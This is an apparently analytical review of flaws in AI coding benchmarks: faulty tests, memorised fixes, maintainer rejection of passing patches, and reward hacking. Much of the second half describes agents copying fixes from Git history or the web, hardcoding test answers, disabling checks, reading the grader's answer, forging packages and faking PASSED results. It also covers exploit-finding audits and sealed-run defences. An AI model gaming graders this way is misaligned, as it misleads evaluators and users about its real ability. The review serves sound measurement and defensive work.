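| Overly strict tests (formerly "narrow") | The pylint tests import a function by a name that the issue never mentions | Correct work fails |
| Underspecified prompt (formerly "wide tests") | The SymPy tests cover two bugs that the issue leaves out | Correct work fails |
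| Misleading prompt | The prompt shows a line starting with one space, but the tests expect two | Correct work fails |
| Low-coverage tests | The tests for a new cache check only how it handles errors, so a cache that stores nothing passes | Incomplete work passes |

The cache example comes from Dan and colleagues, who add two more types. The first is a fault in the grader or the environment. In a task from the project Teleport, the grader skipped a test because a program was missing from the environment, then counted the skipped test as a failure. A grader fault like this can fail an agent whatever code it writes. The second is solution leakage, in which the instruction reveals the answer and makes the task easier than its designers intended. An instruction for the email service Tutanota, for example, specified the function and the block of code to change.

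Benchmark tasks written from scratch can still have overly strict tests. DeepSWE's creators wrote its 113 tasks themselves to avoid contamination. When Anthropic reviewed Fable 5.1's failures on the benchmark, it found that the hidden tests had rejected valid solutions, including some that checked their inputs more carefully than the reference solution did. However, Anthropic was judging its own model's work, and it does not say how many valid solutions were rejected.

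### How scores passed 80% with 30% of tasks faulty

The best score on Pro had reached 80.3% when OpenAI called about 30% of the tasks broken. If every broken task rejected correct solutions, the highest possible score would have been about 70%.

Low-coverage tests account for part of the difference, because an agent can pass them with incomplete work. The engineers chose low coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, or about 69. In the review by agents and a researcher, the figure was 4.1%, or about 30. A score of 80.3% is about 587 passes. The table below compares this with the number of passes if agents solved every sound task and every low-coverage task.

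| | Engineers' count | Agents' and researcher's count |
|---|---|---|
| Sound tasks | 482 | 531 |
| Low-coverage tasks | 69 | 30 |
| Total | 551 (75.4%) | 561 (76.7%) |
| Passes still to explain | 36 | 26 |

At least 26 to 36 passes therefore came from tasks that the reviewers had called broken for other reasons. The agent must have guessed, inferred or remembered the unstated requirement in these tasks, or found the published fix during the run. Some of the tasks may also have been less broken than the reviewers thought. A high score does not prove that the tasks are sound, because errors in opposite directions can partly cancel out.

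Audits that start from failures are likely to miss weak tests. When a good agent fails a task, someone may investigate and find that the test is too strict, but a pass attracts less attention. OpenAI's audit of Verified looked only at tasks that o3 often failed, so it could reveal little about wrong patches that passed. Aggarwal and Hu cite a project called SWE-ABS that looked for such patches by writing stronger tests for Verified. The new tests rejected about 20% of the previously accepted patches from the 30 best submissions. The true share of wrong patches may be lower, because new tests can also be too strict.

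Lenient grading also affects newer benchmarks. *Veritas* (2026) introduces a system that generates graders for agent tasks, and its appendix includes an audit of existing benchmarks' official graders. The audit found both overly lenient and overly strict grading, but leniency was more common. In Terminal-Bench 4.0, for example, the graders for six of the 66 tasks accepted corrupted output that the researchers had confirmed to be defective.

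### Fixes that models remember

OpenAI first noticed signs of contamination in its own models. GPT-5.2 solved 31 Verified tasks that the company had considered almost impossible. In one of them, from the web framework Django, the tests require a new `edit_only` parameter that the issue does not explicitly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning names the parameter and suggests that Django added it around version 4.1 or 4.2, and Django's release notes list it under 4.1.

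Memory helps most on underspecified tasks like this one. A strong model can usually fix a clearly described bug without having seen the original fix, so memory changes few grades on such tasks. But if the tests require a name that appears nowhere in the issue, even a strong model will almost certainly fail unless it remembers the name. As models improve, underspecified tasks make up more of what is left to solve, so further gains depend more on memory. The 31 tasks account for 6.2 percentage points on Verified. The top score had risen by 6.0 points in the previous six months, so differences in what models remember could change scores by about as much as half a year of apparent progress.

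To find out whether other models had also memorised fixes, OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in Verified. GPT-5 had the task's number, description, reference patch and tests. Over 15 turns, it tried different ways of drawing out details, such as writing the first words of a reply for the other model to continue. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task had appeared. GPT-5 might have given away the answers, so a second judge checked the strongest cases for leaks. OpenAI's staff then read the cases that the company published.

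All three models reproduced details of some tasks. GPT-5.2 was given a task number and part of a sentence about a Django login bug, and wrote the exact condition the developer had added. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function changed by a fix in the astronomy library Astropy, and quoted a code comment verbatim. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task number, produced details of the issue and the precise change to Django's rule for valid usernames. OpenAI published these as examples and did not say how many tasks each model had memorised. The same method found fewer and milder cases on Pro, where no model reproduced a whole reference patch. This was one reason OpenAI recommended Pro in February.

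Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, estimated how common such memories are. They showed models each Verified issue piece by piece, without any code, and human experts compared the answers with the real fix. Each model tested showed signs of remembering more than 65% of the tasks. These signs included naming the right file or describing the logic of the repair, which a model could sometimes infer from the issue. Details of the patch or tests are harder to infer, and each model produced them for more than 18% of tasks.

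### Whether memory raises scores

A model may remember a fix but be able to pass the task without it. Several researchers have therefore looked at whether memorisation affects performance, though they have so far found it hard to distinguish memory of a particular fix from general familiarity with a well-known project.

Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, asked two Claude models which files a developer would need to edit to resolve an issue. The models saw no code. In one setting they had only the text of the issue, and in the other they also had a list of the project's files. The researchers repeated the test on BeetleBox, a collection of bugs from other projects, and on two monthly sets from SWE-rebench, a benchmark that regularly adds recent issues. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced these results:

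| Benchmark | Issue only: at least one correct file | Issue only: every correct file | With file list: at least one correct file | With file list: every correct file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 72.8% | 65.0% | 83.6% | 76.0% |
| BeetleBox | 43.0% | 12.2% | 68.6% | 21.0% |
| SWE-rebench, January 2025 | 34.9% | 17.4% | 87.2% | 43.1% |
| SWE-rebench, September 2025 | 34.0% | 12.0% | 74.0% | 28.0% |

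Prathifkumar and colleagues emphasise the second column, where Claude scores more than five times as high on Verified as on BeetleBox. They argue that the model has probably seen the Verified tasks before, because the issue text alone does not contain enough information to find the files.

Part of that gap probably has a simpler explanation, which is that BeetleBox fixes seem to involve more files and are harder to locate in full. If every fix changed only one file, the figures for finding at least one correct file and for finding every correct file would be the same. They are close for Verified but far apart for BeetleBox. Finding at least one file is a fairer comparison, and on that measure the lead falls to 1.7 times.

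When given the file list, Claude 3.5 finds at least one correct file slightly more often on the January 2025 set than on Verified. Without the list, it does about twice as well on Verified. Much of its advantage on Verified therefore seems to come from already knowing which files projects like Django contain. Claude could have learned this from training on the projects' code, without seeing the benchmark's fixes. Even so, this knowledge makes Verified a poor guide to how an agent would do on a company's private code, which the model has never seen.

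Chen and colleagues tested the effect on whole tasks by disguising the projects. Their software renames files, classes and functions consistently, so that Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`, and translates the agent's commands back before running them. It also rewords the issue, reorders the code within files and rewrites some of it without changing what it does. The disguise lowered the scores of four models by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points, with GPT-5.4-mini falling from 46.8% to 35.6%. In the three models tested on each change separately, renaming had the largest effect, and rewording the issue made no difference to two of them.

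The disguise might also make any project harder to work with. To check, Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini on 110 SWE-rebench tasks from after the model's release, and it scored 17.3% both with and without the disguise. They conclude that the disguise removes familiar cues without making the tasks harder. But 17.3% is only 19 tasks. The same proportional drop as on Verified would be a loss of four or five tasks, which random variation between runs could easily hide.

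Anthropic checked its models' patches for memorised code. A Claude model compared each patch with the reference patch and estimated the probability that the submitted patch was memorised. Copied comments or unusual coding choices raised the estimate, but similarities that any competent solution would share did not. Anthropic then removed every task on which the estimate for any of the models exceeded a threshold, and recalculated the scores. At its main threshold, this removed 8% to 15% of the tasks in each of three benchmarks. Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6, originally 13.1 points on Verified and 24.4 on Pro, shrank by at most 3.5 points.

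Anthropic concluded that memorisation did not explain the improvement. The result makes it unlikely that copied patches account for most of the lead, but the filter would probably miss a patch in which the model reproduced one required name from memory and wrote the rest itself. That kind of memory matters on underspecified tasks. Anthropic calls its detectors imperfect, and it saw signs that Mythos Preview had memorised some difficult tasks that the older models could not solve. In one run, the model worked out and tested its own solution, then seemed to recall the reference patch at the end, so the patch would look memorised even though the model had apparently found a solution without it.

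None of these methods shows what a model would have scored if it hadn't memorised the fixes. Getting a model to reproduce a fix proves that it has seen the fix, but not that it used it in the graded run. If the model doesn't reproduce the fix, it may still have memorised it, because another prompt might have worked. Measuring the effect of memorisation directly would require training the same model twice, with and without the benchmark's projects, which would be very expensive for a leading model.

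### What maintainers would merge

Tests cover only part of what a project expects from a patch. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares the automatic grades with the judgement of the code's maintainers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, recruited four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in Verified. They reviewed 296 patches for 95 tasks, written by five models ranging from the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers worked on GitHub as they normally would, without being told who had written each patch, and decided whether they would merge it or request changes.

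METR also mixed in 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. To allow for this strictness, METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. This adjustment reduced the average gap between the automatic grader's scores and the maintainers' lower ones from 34.9 to 24.2 percentage points (standard error 2.7). METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the automatic grader.

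The adjustment assumes that the maintainers were as inconsistent about the models' patches as about the human ones. They may have recognised some of the human patches, since these were already part of their projects. If that made them more generous, 68% is too high and the adjusted gap is too large. However, the gap could also be too small, because METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, although they would normally expect a pull request to include them.

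Some patches were rejected because they did not resolve the issue or broke other code, so the tests had passed faulty work. Others worked but were rejected because they were too long or ignored the project's style. A rejection for style does not make the score wrong as a measure of fixing bugs, though such patches make more work for whoever uses the agent. GPT-5's patches had noticeably more of these quality problems than those of the Anthropic models.

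One of METR's side checks seems to conflict with the audits. METR had assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. When maintainers reviewed 31 such patches from 27 tasks, METR found only one task in which the grader had rejected a valid patch. However, the sample was small and not random, and the result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%. In addition, the audits looked for tests that could reject some correct patch, whereas METR checked particular patches from older models, many of which may have failed because they were wrong.

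METR also converted the results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was about 50 minutes based on the automatic grader's results and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. These figures are rough because most Verified tasks take people less than an hour, so there are few long tasks to base the estimate on.

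METR does not present the gap as a limit on what agents can do. Each model had one attempt and no chance to respond to comments, whereas human developers usually revise their patches after review. Better prompts might also have prevented many of the style problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in the study, was released in September 2025, so the estimate that half of passing patches are unmergeable may not hold for the agents developers use now.

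## How agents get credit without solving the task

Even sound tests cannot show how an agent arrived at its patch. The agent may have copied the developer's fix, written code that works only for the tested cases, or altered the grader's result. These are all forms of reward hacking. The term comes from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by having it attempt many tasks and using a numerical reward to strengthen whatever behaviour scored well. A model receives no reward during an evaluation, but METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) still uses the term, on the view that models learn the behaviour in training and carry it over to evaluations.

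### What counts as reward hacking

Hamin and Edelman of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, define cheating in an evaluation as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluator implemented it. CAISI deliberately ignores whether the instructions banned the shortcut and whether the model should have known better. If an agent copies fixes, its score misstates its coding skill in either case.

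Contamination happens during training, whereas reward hacking happens during the run. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) counts a fix written from memory as honest work because the model already had that knowledge when the run began. CAISI calls answer retrieval "solution contamination", which blurs this distinction, since an agent can look up a fix that developers published after the model's training ended.

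An agent can also pass by mistake, as when it writes an incomplete fix in good faith and a weak test accepts it. The task is then defective, but the agent has not gamed it. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) therefore treats reward hacking as only one kind of unearned pass. In one case that was not reward hacking, an agent put its new tests in the wrong file and passed anyway. In another, an agent stated that a work of art was number 17 on an online list, although its fetch of the page had returned only the list's introduction. This agent appears to have fabricated its answer, but it neither tampered with the grader nor found a leaked answer.

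Permitted tool use is harder to distinguish from cheating. Programmers often search the web and read a project's history, so Gui counts a routine listing of the full history as honest even if it reveals later changes. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, Adams, Patankar and Martin describe a doubtful case from their work at Poolside, which trains coding models. An agent working on a Terminal-Bench task about path tracing, a method of rendering images, found a similar public program called smallpt and used it for inspiration. Adams and colleagues do not dismiss this as cheating, because relating a new problem to a solved one is a key engineering skill.

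### Three routes and the design faults behind them

An agent can retrieve the answer if it can access the fix. Most of these projects use Git, which stores a project's history as a series of snapshots called commits. To build a task, engineers usually copy the whole project and rewind it to the commit before the fix. Gui explains that rewinding does not delete the later commits. Even if the engineers remove the branch containing them, the data stays on disk until Git's clean-up routine discards it, and an agent that knows Git well can read it. An agent with open internet access can also find the fix online, since it is public. The submitted patch reveals little because it is correct code, so the signs of retrieval are in the trace. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists typical signs, such as downloading a patch file or searching for the exact title of the issue.

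An agent can fit its code to the tests when it can read them and they cover only a few cases. If the tests check three inputs, a program that stores the three answers will pass. Such hardcoding is visible in the code, for example as a special rule for a value that appears only in a test, and the program fails on new inputs. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) therefore grades some tasks with altered versions of public tests, whose expected outputs the agent has never seen.

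Hiding the tests makes this harder but does not rule out a crude version. In a run that CAISI reviewed, OpenAI's o4-mini had to fix a bug that made an assertion, a check that stops the program when something is wrong, fail. The issue suggested how to remove the cause, but the model disabled the check instead, and its patch passed.

An agent can interfere with its grading when its code runs alongside the grader, or when the grader relies on a result that the code can change. METR asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip and compared the program's output with a known answer. The model's code found and returned the answer that the scoring program had already computed. It also disabled a step needed for accurate timing, so the program seemed almost infinitely fast. Implausible results like this are one sign of interference, and changes to the tests or to the program that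 runs them are another. The grader in *Multi-step SWE* rebuilds the agent's program from source and runs it under an account that cannot read the expected outputs or write the score.

### Incidents in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025, METR reported how often o3 reward hacked on two sets of tasks. It found reward hacking in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a collection of mostly pass-or-fail tasks, and in at least 30% of runs on RE-Bench, which consists of AI research problems. On one RE-Bench task, o3 did it in every run. METR's leading explanation is that the model can see the entire scoring function in RE-Bench, which makes the function easier to bypass and may give the model the idea. METR knows of only one person who did anything similar on its tasks, although people had a financial incentive to score well.

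Later that year, as Gui recounts, Jacob Kahn reported on SWE-bench's GitHub page that agents were reading later commits that contained the fix. In one run on the testing tool pytest, the agent found that a newer version had already fixed the bug and decided to apply the same change. The maintainers had believed their code hid the later history. They corrected the task environments and said the loophole had affected a tiny fraction of runs. That figure was hard to confirm because the report was based on a quick search and nobody had an automatic way to check older runs.

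In November 2025 CAISI reported that it had searched its past evaluations for cases where models got credit without solving the task, and that staff had confirmed each successful case by hand. Among five models run on 498 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, o3 passed two tasks after looking up newer code, and o4-mini passed five by fitting its code to the tests. Hamin and Edelman give these as 0.1% and 0.2% of all five models' runs and call the figures lower bounds. The five passes are 1% of o4-mini's own runs, and three of the models had no such passes.

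The rate was 4.8% on CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, where an agent must attack a server through a specific known weakness. Some models instead crashed the server by overloading it, and the grader counted that as a success. CAISI also saw many more attempts to cheat than successes. For example, o4-mini edited test files in eight Verified tasks, but the grader restores those files before it runs them.

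Poolside encountered the history loophole in 2026 while training its model Laguna M.1 with reinforcement learning. The model's SWE-Bench Pro score rose by about 20 points over a weekend, to around 64%. That would have put it at the top of the leaderboard, ahead of much larger models, but its scores on other benchmarks had not risen similarly. Adams and colleagues found that Pro's task environments still contained later commits and that the agent was searching them for the fix. Someone had reported this leak the year before. Multi-SWE-bench and the code that builds SWE-PolyBench's environments had the same fault.

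Even with the later commits removed, agents tried to fetch the project from GitHub, and when Poolside blocked GitHub, they looked in web archives and software package registries. Agents from other companies also looked for existing solutions. In a Terminal-Bench task that required transcribing the moves from a video of the game Zork, GPT-5.4 searched for a published list of the moves.

### Experiments that measure the tendency

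The rates in these incidents depend on which shortcuts each benchmark accidentally left open. Several research groups have instead deliberately given agents opportunities to take shortcuts.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini built *ImpossibleBench* (2026) from SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench, a set of algorithmic problems, by making the tests contradict the instructions. One problem is to write a function that counts certain integers. For one input the correct count is 2, but the altered test requires 3. An agent that follows the instructions must fail, so any agent that passes has taken a shortcut. The agents could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times, but they had instructions to leave the tests alone, and to stop and report the problem if a test was faulty.

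GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks and 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks in the version with one altered value per task. Claude models mostly edited the tests. OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods, including code that handled the tested inputs as special cases. When the researchers hid the tests, the pass rate fell to nearly zero. SWE-bench normally hides its tests, so the 76% doesn't estimate how many ordinary SWE-bench passes are false.

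Newer models still take these shortcuts. *The Memory Trap* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 cheated in 60% of the ImpossibleBench runs it finished, Claude Sonnet 5 in 30% and Claude Fable 5 in 22%. When the agents had notes from earlier, harmless sessions, the rates rose to 95%, 49% and 34%. A rate measured in one set-up may therefore not carry over to another. Asking a model whether it approves of shortcuts does not replace testing it. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), GPT-5.6 never endorsed a shortcut in 200 written dilemmas, but it cheated in 86% of 120 runs on impossible coding tasks.

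Agents cheat much less when they can pass honestly. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems and let them read and edit the tests. On the 145 clearly stated problems, GPT-5 wrote code to fit the test answers 0.7% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 did so 2.1% of the time. In the other nine problems, the tests rejected valid answers or contradicted the task. GPT-5 wrote code to fit the test answers on four of these, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so on three. One of the nine asks for any pair of numbers with a certain property, but for one input the tests accept only 20250126 and 1.

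Claude Sonnet 4 also gave what Gabor and colleagues call heuristic solutions to 21% of the clear problems. One of these solved the small cases correctly and printed 0 for all the large ones. The researchers do not count these as reward hacking, since they may be the best an agent can do when it cannot find a full solution.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to build 30 complete programs, ranging from a reader for a common data format to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, such as joining two database tables or grouping rows. Held-out tests combined these features as a real user would. The paper calls the difference between the two pass rates the "reward hacking gap". Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap for Claude Code was 43 to 48 percentage points. The worst gaps were on the largest programs. The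 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code, although size was a weak predictor of the gap (R² = 0.21).

That name for the gap is too strong, because an agent may build every feature honestly and still fail to make them work together. Weaker models had larger gaps, as would be expected if many of the failures were of this kind. At least one agent did game the tests, with a 2,900-line "compiler" that was a table of memorised test inputs. The gap measures how far visible tests overstate a program's quality, whatever the reason.

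In *BaitBench* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026), the shortcut is in the data. In one of the three machine learning tasks, agents make a prediction about each record, and many records share a source, such as a single user. The same users appear in the training data and the public test set, so an agent can look up a user's average instead of modelling the general pattern. The lookup fails on a hidden set with new users. AI judges classified 57.1% of the runs by seven agents as reward hacking. Rates ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5, which logged no experiments in over half its runs, to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6.

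In half of the runs, the agent's only stated goal was to improve the public score. An engineer could fairly argue that a lookup by user is a sensible way to do that. In the other half, the prompt warned against this kind of shortcut, but the rate was still 54.0%.

Gui tested what agents do when there is no answer to find. Nine models each attempted 20 tasks three times. The tasks involved Linux, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM, and came from a private collection. The network was off and the Git history contained no later commits. The agents could read files but not change them, so they had to plan a fix rather than submit one. Nearly every model looked for the answer anyway, searching first for later commits, then in Git's internal storage and then across the rest of the disk. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reasoned that it was in a benchmark and that benchmarks sometimes leave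 the fix behind.

These searches could not raise a score, and some may have been innocent. Gui's most serious category includes listing the installed libraries, which a programmer might do for ordinary reasons. Gui also chose tasks hard enough to trigger the behaviour, and no model attempted it on two of the easier tasks.

Claude Opus 4.8 was the exception among the nine. It was flagged on only one task, where the search was a normal part of the work. Gui concludes that recent Claude models no longer have the problem, but other results contradict this. Opus 4.8 cheated in 60% of its finished ImpossibleBench runs, and Cursor, which makes coding software, found that the model's SWE-Bench Pro score at the highest effort setting fell sharply in sealed runs.

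### Learned shortcut or unclear instructions

Gui argues that models learned to search for answers in training environments that leaked them. That would explain why different models use similar sequences of commands and why they search even when there is nothing to find. But Gui studied finished models and did not observe their training. Poolside's weekend jump is more direct evidence because the score rose while the model was in training. Even so, models do not always develop this habit easily. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes training on about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Qwen models learned to use the exploits very slowly unless the researchers explicitly asked them to look for exploits.

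Alternatively, agents may be making a reasonable guess about an unclear task. Programmers save time by checking whether someone has already fixed a bug, and few benchmark prompts forbid this. Adams and colleagues think part of the problem is that nobody has told agents clearly enough what counts as cheating. Most of the cheating in EvilGenie was on problems with faulty tests, which fits this view.

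If misunderstanding were the main cause, a clear instruction should stop the behaviour. Two of the experiments tried this:

| Experiment | Model | Cheating with looser instructions | Cheating with stricter instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImpossibleBench, LiveCodeBench tasks | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| ImpossibleBench, LiveCodeBench tasks | o3 | over 85% | 33% |
| ImpossibleBench, SWE-bench tasks | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
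| ImpossibleBench, SWE-bench tasks | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| BaitBench | GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| BaitBench | Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| BaitBench | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% |

Unclear instructions explain most of GPT-5's behaviour on the short LiveCodeBench problems. The loosest prompt for those problems told the model to both follow the specification and pass all the tests, which was impossible. On the larger tasks and in BaitBench, clearer instructions made much less difference. METR likewise found that telling o3 not to cheat barely reduced its cheating on one optimisation task.

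Many agents also seem to recognise that they are cheating. METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan for the graphics chip task followed the user's intention, and it answered no every time. In BaitBench, six of the seven agents showed awareness of the problem in at least 88% of the runs where they cheated. Misunderstanding therefore explains at most part of the behaviour, and better prompts alone will not remove it.

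Adams and colleagues added a sentence to Pro's prompts that forbids copying from online solutions or from other parts of the project's history. Reward hacking decreased but did not stop. Poolside still sees a reason to include the rule, because an evaluator can then fairly penalise an agent that breaks it.

### The BenchJack audit

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, examined the benchmarks instead of the agents. Their system, BenchJack, directs a coding agent to study a benchmark's code, find its weak points and build an exploit that scores as high as possible without doing the tasks. The exploit has to go through the official grading process and use only information and actions that a model would have in a normal run. BenchJack built a working exploit for all ten benchmarks in the audit. On nine of them the exploit scored almost perfectly, including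 SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench. BenchJack reported 219 flaws in eight classes:

| Class of flaw | What it means | Benchmarks where it was a main flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the grader share an environment | SWE-Bench Pro, FrontierSWE, SkillsBench, Terminal-Bench |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference solution | MLE-Bench, WebArena |
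| Code execution in the grader | The grader runs input that the agent controls | NetArena, AgentBench |
| Prompt injection | Text in the answer can manipulate an AI judge | None |
| Weak string matching | Keywords alone can earn credit | WebArena |
| Gaps in the grading logic | The grader checks something easier than the task | MLE-Bench |
| Trust in untrusted output | The grader believes results that the agent can alter | SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro, FrontierSWE, OSWorld |
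| Excessive permissions | The agent has access that it does not need | None |

Most flaws affected either a single task or the whole benchmark, and one benchmark-wide flaw can make the entire score meaningless. In SWE-bench Verified, the grader restores its own test files but leaves other files that the agent has added, and one such file can rewrite the test results. Patches blocked nearly all of the original exploits, but BenchJack then found new ones in SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench because the patches had not separated the agent's code from the grader.

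These results are not evidence that any published score came from an exploit. BenchJack was told to find one and could study the grader's code in advance, whereas an ordinary agent is given a bug to fix and usually cannot see the grader. On Verified, BenchJack's exploit passed nearly every task, but CAISI confirmed cheating in only 7 of 2,490 runs. The models CAISI tested date from 2025, so the rate for current agents may be different.

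Evidence about a particular score has to come from the runs behind it. Wang and colleagues cite the coding model IQuest-Coder-V1, whose developers claimed 81.4% on SWE-bench. According to a report on the model's GitHub page, the agent copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the commit history. Those answers account for about 20 percentage points of the score, but the copying may have added less than that, because the agent might have solved some of those tasks without it.

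## Sealing the run and measuring how far the score falls

A trace can show that an agent copied a fix, but not whether it could have written one itself. To find out, an evaluator can seal the channels through which the agent could reach the answers, rerun it on the same tasks, and compare the scores. If nothing else has changed, the drop estimates how much answer retrieval had raised the original score.

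### Closing the channels

Repository history is the easiest channel for an agent to reach, because reading it requires no network access. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) removed the later commits from SWE-Bench Pro's containers, the isolated environments where agents work. They left a single branch ending at the task's starting commit, so the agent could still read the earlier history. Cursor replaced the whole history with one commit and restored the history only for grading.

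Removing later commits is usually enough for a bug fix, since the earlier versions still contain the bug, but other kinds of task need more. *AuraForge* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) built tasks by cutting an existing feature out of a project and asking the agent to restore it. Earlier commits also contained parts of that feature, and agents kept using them even after the researchers hid the commits with the reference version. The researchers therefore deleted the entire history. They also deleted installed copies of the project because agents had recovered code from them, in some cases from the Python packages that came with the agents' own scaffold.

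Dan and colleagues use the strictest network rule, under which an agent's container can reach only the server that runs the model while the agent works on a Pro V2 task. They switch off the scaffold's web tools separately because some of them run outside the container. They reopen the network for grading because 32 tasks download dependencies while their tests run.

Cursor's version also lets agents install packages from approved registries, through a proxy that the company calls a best-effort control. This helps with legitimate work, but a registry may also hold other releases of the project the agent is working on. Adams and colleagues saw an agent try to download a release of Astropy to read the file its task was about. *MemDev-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for the memory systems of coding agents, also keeps network access for dependencies, but a program inspects each command and blocks any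 that would access outside solutions or repository history.

A filter that checks commands must cover every way to disguise a request. In one V2 run, Gemini disguised a request for a Go package as traffic to the model's server, but the network rule still blocked it.

Few benchmarks have such a rule. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) surveyed several, including SWE-bench, and found none that enforced isolation at the network level. SWE-bench leaves the network policy to the agent framework, so two published SWE-bench scores may come from runs with different network access.

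Agents can also copy from each other. *DoGBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can write software documentation, includes an audit of an earlier version of the benchmark. In 31% of runs the agent retrieved the original pull request, and in a further 6% it copied from other agents' earlier runs, which were on the same machine. Each run therefore needs a fresh environment.

The comparison is only fair if the model, effort setting, scaffold, prompt, time limit, tasks and grader stay the same. Gupta and colleagues kept the internet off in both conditions and changed only the later history, so their result isolates its effect. They ran each model five times on all 731 tasks, which gives each score a margin of error of about 1.6 points, so a fall of less than about 2.3 points could be chance. Cursor closed the history and the network together, so we can't tell from its figures how much each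 contributed.

### Grading in a fresh container

When agents cannot fetch what they need, some fake a passing result. The original Pro harness ran the hidden tests in the container the agent had just used. It restored the test files first, but not the programs that run them. Dan and colleagues showed that a scripted agent could get full marks without editing any source code by replacing `python3` with a script that prints "PASSED".

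Real agents did something similar on V2 tasks written in Go. When they could not download a dependency, some edited the package copies stored on the machine or made up a version of the missing package. Gemini did this in three tasks, and Opus 5 and Inkling also forged a package. These changes were outside the project's files, so they did not appear in the submitted patch.

To stop this, the V2 harness saves the agent's changes to the project as a patch, applies the patch to a fresh copy of the original container, and runs the hidden tests there. Replaced programs and forged packages stay in the old container. All the forgeries that Dan and colleagues describe passed in the agent's container and failed in the clean one. If the grades from the two containers disagree, the harness grades the patch twice more in clean containers and takes the majority of the three clean results, so that one unreliable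 test run doesn't decide the outcome.

Both grades come from the same attempt, so an evaluator can count these false passes without rerunning the agent. However, clean grading doesn't catch answer retrieval, because a copied fix is part of the patch and still passes in a fresh container.

### Cursor's study

Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a 2026 Cursor study, is the best-known comparison of open and sealed runs. It used an AI auditor to review 731 traces of Claude Opus 4.8 at its "Max" effort setting on SWE-Bench Pro. The auditor was given the task and the whole trace but not the grade, and it classified 63% of the successful runs as having retrieved the known answer.

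Agents copied mostly from the web. In 57% of all traces, the agent found the merged pull request or the corrected file online and reproduced the fix almost word for word. In 9%, it took the fix from the repository's history. One agent found a copy of SWE-bench online that exposed the hidden tests and the reference patch.

Cursor then reran the benchmark with both channels closed, and did the same for SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of 300 tasks in nine programming languages.

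| Benchmark | Model | Open run | Sealed run | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | Not listed | Not listed | Under 1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |
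| SWE-bench Multilingual | GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.0% | 75.2% | 3.8 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |

Sealing changes comparisons between models as well as individual scores. On Multilingual, Opus 4.8 leads Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points in the open runs and by 6.0 in the sealed ones, so sealing removes more than half of the apparent progress. Composer 2.5 leads Opus 4.6 in the open runs but trails it in the sealed ones, although both differences are small for a benchmark of 300 tasks.

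Cursor has a commercial interest in the result. It makes Composer 2.5 and has its own benchmark, CursorBench, built from private projects. Jain recommends this kind of benchmark, so evidence against public benchmarks helps Cursor. But Composer's score fell the most on Pro, and Jain says that Cursor does not treat the model's open score as reliable.

Cursor's 14.1-point fall applies only to its own set-up, where the open score was unusually high, so it is not a valid correction for scores that other organisations published. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives Opus 4.8 a Pro score of 69.2%, which is already below Cursor's sealed result. Gupta and colleagues measured 68.5% with the internet off.

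### How much the copying added

Of the tasks it passed, Opus 4.8 could solve some of the 63% as well as the other 37%. If it could solve only the 37%, its score would have fallen by much more than 14 points.

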